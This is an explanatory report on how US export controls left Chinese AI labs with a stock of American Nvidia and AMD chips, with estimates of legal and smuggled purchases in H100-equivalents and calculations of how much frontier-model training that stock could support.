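# Chinese Frontier AI Training on Stockpiled Western Chips and Its Limits

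## How US export controls left China with a stock of American chips

Chinese companies have trained most of their large AI models on American-designed chips, mainly Nvidia's. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of such chips to China through a series of export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The controls block new shipments but do not remove chips already in China. Between one rule and the next, Chinese buyers could usually still order some American chips legally, and they ordered very large numbers. Smugglers brought in more. Chinese companies therefore own a great deal of American AI hardware that they can run but cannot easily replace. This hardware has helped laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai draw closer to their American rivals, and people disagree about how long it can keep them close.

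### What the chips do

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and most of the work of training or using it consists of multiplying tables of numbers together. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does this multiplication in bulk. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which apply one instruction to many more numbers at once than an ordinary computer processor can. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have also contained special units for table multiplication. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the first version of these units could multiply two four-by-four tables and add a third in a single tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps.

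Engineers measure a chip's peak speed in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second on numbers that can have a fractional part. The speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. 16-bit arithmetic is faster than 32-bit and uses half the memory.

A chip rarely reaches its peak speed because it has to wait for data. A large model's parameters do not fit in the processor's small caches, so they sit beside it in stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and stream in as the processor needs them. The wait has become a bigger problem with each generation. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 1.4 years, while the speed of their memory took more than three years to double. A large model also needs hundreds or thousands of chips, which split the work and pass partial results to each other over links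 called the interconnect. If these links are slow, every chip waits for the others.

How much a chip's arithmetic speed, memory speed and interconnect matter depends on the job. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data while thousands of chips work together for weeks, so arithmetic and interconnect matter a lot. Post-training refines the pretrained model for particular tasks and behaviour. Much of it now consists of having the model write many answers and rewarding the good ones, so it partly resembles inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. The model produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and the chip must read the parameters from memory again for every fragment, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed in inference.

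### What counts as the stock

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* sorts the chips that make up the country's computing power into four groups: those Chinese companies bought legally from abroad, those smuggled in, those Chinese firms designed themselves, and those in foreign data centres that Chinese customers use remotely. From here on, "the stock" means the legally bought and smuggled chips together, about 900,000 H100-equivalents on ChinaTalk's median estimates. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed divided by that of one Nvidia H100.

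The stock excludes chips from Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese designers because a Chinese company can order more of them without US approval. It also excludes chips rented abroad. Chinese customers don't own these and can lose access overnight if US rules change or the foreign provider ends the service, whereas a server in a Chinese data centre keeps working whatever BIS decides.

### The 2022 rule, the A800 and the H800

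ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported that on 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China. The A100 had been on sale since 2020, but the H100, its much faster successor, was only just reaching customers. Chinese companies had therefore bought many A100s and almost no H100s by then.

The general rule followed in October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, for a chip that met two conditions. First, the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to come to 4,800 or more. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800, as does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations. Second, its links to other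 chips had to carry a total of 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. BIS took both figures from the manufacturer's advertised specifications, such as those in a manual or brochure.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both the arithmetic threshold of 4,800 and the threshold for link speed. The A100 scores about 5,000 on the arithmetic test and the H100 nearly 16,000, but Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by slowing only the links. It did this with the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same silicon as the A100 and H100 with the links cut below the threshold. The H800 also lost most of its 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use and AI developers mostly don't. Nvidia left the memory unchanged because the rule expressly excluded traffic between a chip and its memory from the link-speed total.

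Estimates at the time differed on how much the slower links hurt performance. In 2023 Tom's Hardware, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said it might take three H800s to do the work of one H100. BIS came to think that the China versions offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and ChinaTalk calls them "barely downgraded". Later evidence supports BIS's view. The penalty depends on how often the chips exchange data, which programmers can change, and DeepSeek later trained a leading model on a few thousand H800s. Tencent had already announced an H800 training cluster in April 2023.

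### The 2023 rule and the H20

BIS closed the gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping link speed as a test, which left only the arithmetic score. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that officials wanted a limit well below 4,800 because they worried about Chinese companies training large models on greater numbers of weaker chips. But a limit of 1,600 alone would have covered discontinued data-centre products and ordinary gaming cards. BIS therefore added a measure of how modern a chip is, called performance density, which is the arithmetic score divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Newer chips have a higher performance density because they need less silicon to reach a given arithmetic score.

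A data-centre chip needed a full licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. A chip below those limits needed an expedited licence for export to China if it scored from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. All other data-centre chips could go to China freely. The A800 and H800 kept their full arithmetic performance, so they reached the 4,800 threshold and needed a full licence.

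Nvidia's next product, the H20, barely fits within the remaining limits. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* listed it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying by 16 gives a score of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. Its density, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gave as 2.9, was also below the separate threshold of 3.2 that would have restricted it. Dividing the score by the density implies a processor of a little over 800 square millimetres. This is the same large piece of silicon as the H100's, running at about 15% of the H100's speed. At full speed, its density would be about 19.

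Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but not its memory, which the 2023 rule did not measure. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 on the standard H100, and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. It is a poor substitute for the H100 in training, but published estimates of its inference performance differ widely. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated before the launch that one of Nvidia's new China-only chips would run language models over 20% faster than an H100. Nikkei Asia later put the H20's inference capability at only 20% of the H100's. Nikkei's figure seems to be based on arithmetic speed, which is the wrong measure for much of inference, and ChinaTalk also judges the H20 arguably stronger than the H100 at serving users. Any count in H100-equivalents, including ChinaTalk's own, therefore understates what the stockpiled H20s add for inference, though it is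 a fair guide to what they add to a big training run.

The 2023 rule did limit China's access to chips for training. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that by 2025 the best chip on sale in the United States was, by the arithmetic score, 3.54 times as fast as the best one the 2022 rule would have allowed, and 23.6 times as fast as the H20.

### April 2025

NVIDIA could sell the H20 to China without a licence for about a year. On 9 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025), the US government told the company that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or some combination of the two. Five days later the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress,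 argued that this had already happened, pointing to a Tencent facility that used H20s to train a large model, very likely in breach of a separate American rule on supercomputers.

In 2022 BIS restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links. In 2023 BIS dropped the link test and set limits on two measures of arithmetic performance, so Nvidia slowed the arithmetic. In 2025 the government based its limits on the features that Nvidia had left strong, and no redesign followed that both the US and Chinese governments would accept. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes the company as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market by January 2026.

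The table lists the chips that matter most for the stock. Speeds are in H100-equivalents, converted using ChinaTalk's rates, and the last column covers sales that needed no special licence.

| Chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Arithmetic score | Memory | Interconnect | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | about 5,000 | up to 80 GB | 600 GB/s or more | 2020 to August 2022 |
| H100 | 1 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 600 GB/s or more | effectively none |
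| A800 | 0.32 | about 5,000 | as A100 | below 600 GB/s | after the October 2022 rule, until October 2023 |
| H800 | 1 | about 15,800 | as H100 | below 600 GB/s | in use by April 2023, banned October 2023 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 2,368 | 96 GB | no limit under the 2023 rule | first half of 2024 to April 2025 |

### Buying ahead of the deadline

Chinese buyers had reason to buy a year's worth of AI chips in advance. Any replacement Nvidia could offer them was likely to be banned or worse in some respect than the chip it replaced, and chips already delivered avoided both risks. Without such restrictions, buying that far ahead is ordinarily a bad idea because much faster chips will soon be available.

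In August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had $5 billion of Nvidia chips on order, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery within the year, according to the Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023), which cited the Financial Times. When BIS announced new limits that October, it allowed 30 days before they took effect. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia was pushing to ship some of its 2024 orders before then. The government then told Nvidia that the rule applied to its main data-centre chips immediately, which held up more than $5 billion of 2024 orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and others.

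ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a Nikkei Asia report. In early 2025 they asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, roughly a full year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The orders were worth more than $12 billion. The companies also needed chips for inference, which the H20 is good at, because DeepSeek's models had become hugely popular at the start of the year and Tencent had begun building them into its messaging app WeChat in February. An executive at one Chinese technology company explained the H20 purchases to Nikkei: "it wasn't banned at the time, and given its strong performance, why not?"

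The ban came in April, before the three companies had received the million chips they had asked for. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April, and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. At the price of about $12,000 per chip that the rush orders imply, the quarter's sales to all customers come to somewhat under 400,000 chips, far short of the million.

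The last and biggest buying rush added much more to Chinese companies' capacity to serve users than to their capacity to train models. Eugene Lee, a Hong Kong engineer interviewed by Nikkei, said that many large models were still trained on H100s and H800s that companies had obtained earlier, and that running down that stock could seriously hinder the next generation of models.

Washington has since changed the terms again. It licensed a small number of H20s in August 2025, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) describes how it opened a route for exports of the much faster H200 from December. It also now requires licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

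## How many American chips China holds

The estimate that China holds about 900,000 H100-equivalents of American chips combines a fairly reliable figure for legal purchases with a very uncertain one for smuggled chips. Analysts can work out roughly how many chips Chinese companies bought legally because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue. Smugglers don't publish their sales, and estimates of what they brought in differ by hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents.

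### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

*AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the usual formula for H100 equivalents, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Both speeds must be for "dense" operations, in which the chip does every multiplication in full. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed that a chip reaches only when it can skip multiplications by zero.

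The A100 does 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second and the H100 about 1,980 trillion, so one A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100. The H20 does 296 trillion and counts as 0.15, so nearly seven H20s equal one H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a similar ratio. It puts the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has faster memory, at more than six times the H20's processing power.

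The formula greatly undercounts the H20 for inference. It converts China's roughly 1.5 million H20s to about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by memory speed, the same chips would match about 1.25 million H200s, since the H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and the H200 reads 4.8. Inference depends on both arithmetic and memory, because arithmetic speed mostly determines how fast a chip processes a user's question and memory speed mostly determines how fast it writes the answer. The true value of the H20s for serving users therefore lies between the two figures, well above 224,000.

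The formula also undercounts the newest chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles its speed with little loss of quality. The H100 gets no such speedup, and an 8-bit measure misses this difference. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that by this index the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times.

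Chip stocks with the same total computing power can differ greatly in how useful they are for training. ChinaTalk compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, closely linked in a few data centres. The other has about 7 million chips, nearly all of them weak. ChinaTalk argues that only the first could train the next generation of frontier models, because the weak chips would spend too much of their time exchanging data. China's legal purchases look more like the second country's stock.

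### Chips bought legally

ChinaTalk published its count in 2026, taking most of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Number bought | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
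| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,500 |
| Total | 1.97 million | | about 460,000 |

The H20 makes up about three quarters of the chips and nearly half of the H100-equivalents. Nvidia's A100, A800 and H800, which are better suited to a large training run, add up to only about 217,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia does not publish sales by model, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. It estimates how much of Nvidia's quarterly AI hardware revenue came from each chip, then divides by the chip's price. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s at about $12,000 each, which makes about 1.5 million chips. Other evidence supports this estimate. Reuters reported that analysts put H20 shipments in 2024 at about one million, and the final rush in early 2025 added somewhat under 400,000. For the A800 and H800, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's total sales to China, which were 19% of its data-centre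 revenue while those chips were legal.

The A100 is the hardest chip to count because Nvidia sold the same version everywhere. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of all A100s before the 2022 controls, which is the main reason ChinaTalk's estimate of legal purchases ranges from 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia chips sold officially to China since 2022 is 400,000. The two estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data.

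The AMD figure may be too low. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts AMD's AI card deliveries in China at 160,000, about five times ChinaTalk's figure. If all of those were MI308Xs, they would add about 84,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI doubts whether AMD ever shipped that chip in large numbers. Either way, the difference is small relative to the total.

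### Estimates of smuggled chips

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China. Resellers advertise to attract customers, so journalists have been able to find them, count them and ask how much they sell.

The later estimates build on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. The estimate comes from multiplying a plausible number of resellers by a plausible number of chips each sold in a year.

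ChinaTalk counted those 140,000 chips as one H100-equivalent each because it reasoned that smugglers would mostly choose the H100 and H200. For 2025 it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew a random value for each uncertain input from a range of likely values, calculated the result, and repeated this 200,000 times. The median for the year was 312,000 H100-equivalents. This was 30% higher than its earlier median of 240,000 because US prosecutors had since charged people at the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia hardware worth about $2.5 billion. ChinaTalk's total for both years is 452,000, with a range from 193,500 to 1.3 million.

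Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the number from both ends of the smuggling route.

Epoch AI listed every allegation of diverted or missing chips it could find in indictments and press investigations. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that total comes from two cases, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000). Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI discounted these cases because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For Megaspeed, its estimates range from none to all of the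 50,000 missing chips reaching China.

Epoch AI then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators and reporters have found 25% of the diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. It bases this guess on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI used a version of the CNAS method. It assumed 38 to 150 resellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for the months after the H20 ban, when the Financial Times found one reseller that had sold almost $400 million of hardware. It also added a share for companies that import chips directly. This gave about 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the export end. Both sets have a long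 tail of very high values, so the median of the blend was closer to the higher figure than a plain average would be.

Epoch AI attributes the gap with ChinaTalk mainly to the mix of chips. It believes Blackwell chips made up a larger share of those smuggled in 2025, about half, and a Blackwell B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s. The Financial Times provides good evidence for this, describing the B200 as the most sought-after and most widely available smuggled chip. But Epoch AI also counts 30% more chips for 2025, 280,000 against ChinaTalk's 216,000, and values each at about 1.7 H100-equivalents against 1.4. The larger count explains more of the difference than the mix does.

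Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis of customs records, which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents from one country. Some of these may be the same chips as in the known cases. Even so, the gap and Epoch AI's list of allegations both make the low end of ChinaTalk's range, under 200,000 from all routes, look unlikely. Nothing published so far is enough to decide between 452,000 and 660,000.

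### Hardware found in China

Chinese tenders, company announcements and loan records show American chips on the ground, though in far smaller numbers than the estimates.

A November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by Mint, reported Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that rely on restricted Nvidia processors, though many are only plans. The plan for a 6.2 billion yuan centre in Xianyou county, Fujian, lists H100s, but its backers were still looking for partners. A proposed project in Inner Mongolia would use 625 H200 servers. In Gansu, a local company awarded a 1.16 billion yuan construction contract in July for a centre with about 3,072 Nvidia processors. The tender specifies H100s and H200s, but the documents do not show that the chips were delivered. Tenders are evidence that buyers expect to obtain restricted chips, but not that the chips are in China.

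The government of Wuxi, near Shanghai, announced in March 2025 that a cluster built on H800s had begun operating, and the listed company Damingcheng disclosed in June that its computing venture had set up another in Fujian. Nvidia sold the H800 legally until October 2023, so these clusters are not necessarily signs of smuggling, but they do show that the legally bought part of the stock is in use.

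Small purchases by universities are better evidence of smuggling because the buyers name chips that Nvidia could not legally ship. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found in Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts with little-known suppliers. In trade data, C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It considers both counts too low because it could include only chips named in documents.

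Companies at a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project have offered Nvidia hardware as loan collateral, according to filings described in *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a November 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. One firm borrowed 96 million yuan against equipment that included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Such racks can weigh 1.5 tonnes or more, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed they were too big to smuggle. Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Another firm listed a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, and 32 servers with H200s.

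That second firm, Shanghai Kezhan, also appears in shipping records. In May 2025 it received an $11 million consignment flown in from Malaysia. The paperwork listed the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, far more than a storage chassis and about as much as a server full of H100s or H200s. At that price, the consignment contained about 42 machines. It fits the gap in the Malaysian customs data well.

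The evidence in this group covers at most a few thousand identified chips, excluding the legal H800 clusters. It shows that smugglers can deliver even the largest Blackwell systems and that some Chinese lenders accept them as collateral. The estimates of hundreds of thousands of chips rest on the indictments, the missing Megaspeed chips, the reseller market and assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

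### The stock as part of China's total

ChinaTalk's supply-side count puts the total computing power available to Chinese companies at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Only about a third of this comes from the American chips that China holds.

| Source of computing power | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from American companies | about 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
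| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Replacing ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling with Epoch AI's raises the estimated stock from about 910,000 to 1.12 million H100-equivalents. Around a million is a fair working figure. The true number is unlikely to fall outside the range of about 590,000 to 1.9 million, which comes from adding up the low and high ends of ChinaTalk's ranges.

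A colleague at ChinaTalk estimated the total separately, from demand. He first estimated that serving Chinese AI uses such as chatbots, business services, recommendation algorithms, video generation and surveillance would take about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips that serve users run only about 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks, so about 431,000 are needed. Training adds about 128,000, for a minimum of 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, since many are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

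The match with the supply-side count is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the assumed 20% utilization rate, which comes from conversations and the range others commonly propose. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The low rate is also hard to reconcile with the million H100-equivalents of rented chips in the supply-side count, since customers have little reason to rent chips that stand idle 80% of the time. The demand estimate is more useful as a rough minimum.

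An official Chinese figure provides another rough check, this time on chips inside the country. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One H100 performs about one petaflop, or 1,000 trillion operations a second, in 16-bit arithmetic. If the official figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.8 million for the sum of ChinaTalk's medians for legal, smuggled and domestic chips.

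### Compared with the rest of the world

Epoch AI estimates that the main chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the number operating at perhaps 16 million. The Chinese stock was therefore about 5% of all the computing power sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also puts China's share at just over 5%, but it counts legal purchases and Huawei's chips and leaves out smuggled ones. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly five times the Chinese stock. Epoch AI's newer estimate from customs records, published in October 2026, puts about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States.

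World AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so a country that held 5% of it and stopped buying chips would hold about 2% a year later. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's own AI chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about twice the capacity of the American chips China had acquired over five years.

### What the counts leave out

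ChinaTalk's total includes every chip sold or smuggled, and its largest omission is that it doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 because a chip probably lasts between three and six years. If so, many of the A100s bought in 2020 and 2021 are near or past the end of their lives. Losing every A100 would take 62,000 H100-equivalents off the total, about 13% of the legal purchases. Steady losses across all models could remove even more, but the amount depends on failure rates that no Chinese company publishes.

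Counts of chips bought also include chips that are not yet running, such as those in warehouses. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its direct customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not run in a data centre until weeks or months later.

Other omissions lower the main estimates. They cover sales and smuggling only to the end of 2025, so they miss any chips that have arrived since, including any H200s bought under American licences. They leave out gaming cards, which some AI developers use, and the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2023. They also exclude smuggling before 2024, which CNAS judged at the time to be small.

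## How much compute a frontier model takes

To turn a count of chips into a limit on what they can train, multiply it by their speed and by time. The result is a number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × achieved share of peak × seconds

The number of chips means those working together on one run, usually far fewer than a company owns. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications. The H800 and H100 both peak at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or nearly 10^15, and the peak is higher for developers who train partly in 8-bit arithmetic. Time is the length of the run, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. The achieved share of peak speed is the hardest to determine because it depends on the model, the software and the links between chips.

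### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip's peak speed assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy on every clock cycle. Real chips fall short of that even on matrix multiplication, the task that suits them best. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites SemiAnalysis tests in which H100s doing only matrix multiplication reached 70–75% of peak.

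Training a model adds many steps in which the chip mostly waits. Updating the parameters takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing to memory, as do parts of attention, the mechanism that relates each word to the words before it. Chips also wait for one another. If a chip starts at 72% and then spends half its time waiting, it ends up at 36%.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that H800s achieve 15–35% of peak performance in pretraining. This range is lower than the one Epoch AI normally uses, partly because the H800 has slower links between chips. For reinforcement learning (reward-based post-training), their main text assumes 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%. Both ranges are lower than in pretraining because generating answers depends on memory speed. A third of peak is therefore a good result for H800s in pretraining,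 and above both ranges for reinforcement learning.

### All the H800s for 90 days

Chinese companies legally bought about 116,000 H800s, which have a combined peak of 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP per second. Running at 35% of that peak for 90 days, they would deliver about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Nobody could do this in practice, since the chips belong to competing companies and sit in different data centres. The calculation gives a ceiling for the best training chips that China bought legally.

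The same pool provides about 250 million chip-hours in 90 days. That is close to the 246 million H100-hours, worth about $490 million, that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Yet Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the 3.1 × 10^26 that the H800s would deliver. The two Grok 4 figures imply that xAI's chips achieved about 57% of their peak performance. xAI may have run its chips unusually well or trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic, or the estimate may be too high. Both figures rest on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

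### What leading models have used

When a developer doesn't say how many chips it used or for how long, analysts can estimate the compute from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Pretraining compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Most leading Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the parameters works on each token, so only those active parameters count.

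According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's largest 2026 model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the active parameters and the tokens gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a figure that the blogger wanger-sjtu (2026) also gives. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula. K2's successor, Kimi K3, activates 104.2 billion parameters per token, according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026). If Moonshot pretrained K3 on somewhere between K2's number of tokens and V4-Pro's, it used between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

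The table's figures for V4-Pro and K3 come from these calculations and cover pretraining only. The figures for the other models are Epoch AI's estimates. The last column shows how long the pooled H800s would take to do the same arithmetic at 35% of peak.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | Days for all H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | speculative | 144 |
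| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | likely | 101 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | speculative | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | likely | 10 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 1–2 × 10^25 | | 3–6 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | speculative | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | | 3 |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | likely | 1.3 |
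| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | confident | 1 |

In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a "confident" compute figure should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within 10 and a "speculative" one to within 30. The figures for Chinese models are mostly firmer because their developers publish parameter and token counts. The list gives no figure for the strongest American models of late 2025, such as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

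Even with errors that large, the table shows that the pooled H800s have far more computing power than any of these Chinese models needed. About 3,600 H800s, or 3% of the legal purchases, could pretrain a model the size of V4-Pro in 90 days at 35% of peak performance. At 15%, the job would take about 8,400 chips.

The largest training runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about an eighth of the compute of Grok 4, but GPT-5 scored 150 to Grok 4's 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Until GPT-5, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best American models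 in reasoning by three to six months, although its pretraining run used only about 10^25 FLOP.

### Longer runs, lower shares and fewer chips

The four factors multiply, so halving any one of them halves the total.

| Chips | Days | Achieved share | FLOP delivered | Comparable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 90 | 35% | 3.1 × 10^26 | Grok 3 |
| 116,000 | 180 | 35% | 6.2 × 10^26 | Grok 4 |
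| 116,000 | 90 | 15% | 1.3 × 10^26 | two GPT-5s |
| 11,600 | 90 | 35% | 3.1 × 10^25 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 11,600 | 90 | 15% | 1.3 × 10^25 | Qwen3-Max |

The rows with 11,600 chips are closer to what one company might devote to a run. Even at the low end of the achieved share, a tenth of the H800s is enough to train any of the Chinese models in the earlier table except perhaps K3 and Qwen3-Max. Those chips would need about four and a half months to match the upper estimate for K3.

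A company with too few chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. If it must finish a model by a fixed date, it loses a day of computing for each day it waits to start, but it can use the better methods that researchers have found in the meantime. Past a certain training length, starting later with better methods gives a better model. Epoch AI calculates that this length is about 9 months, assuming that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year.

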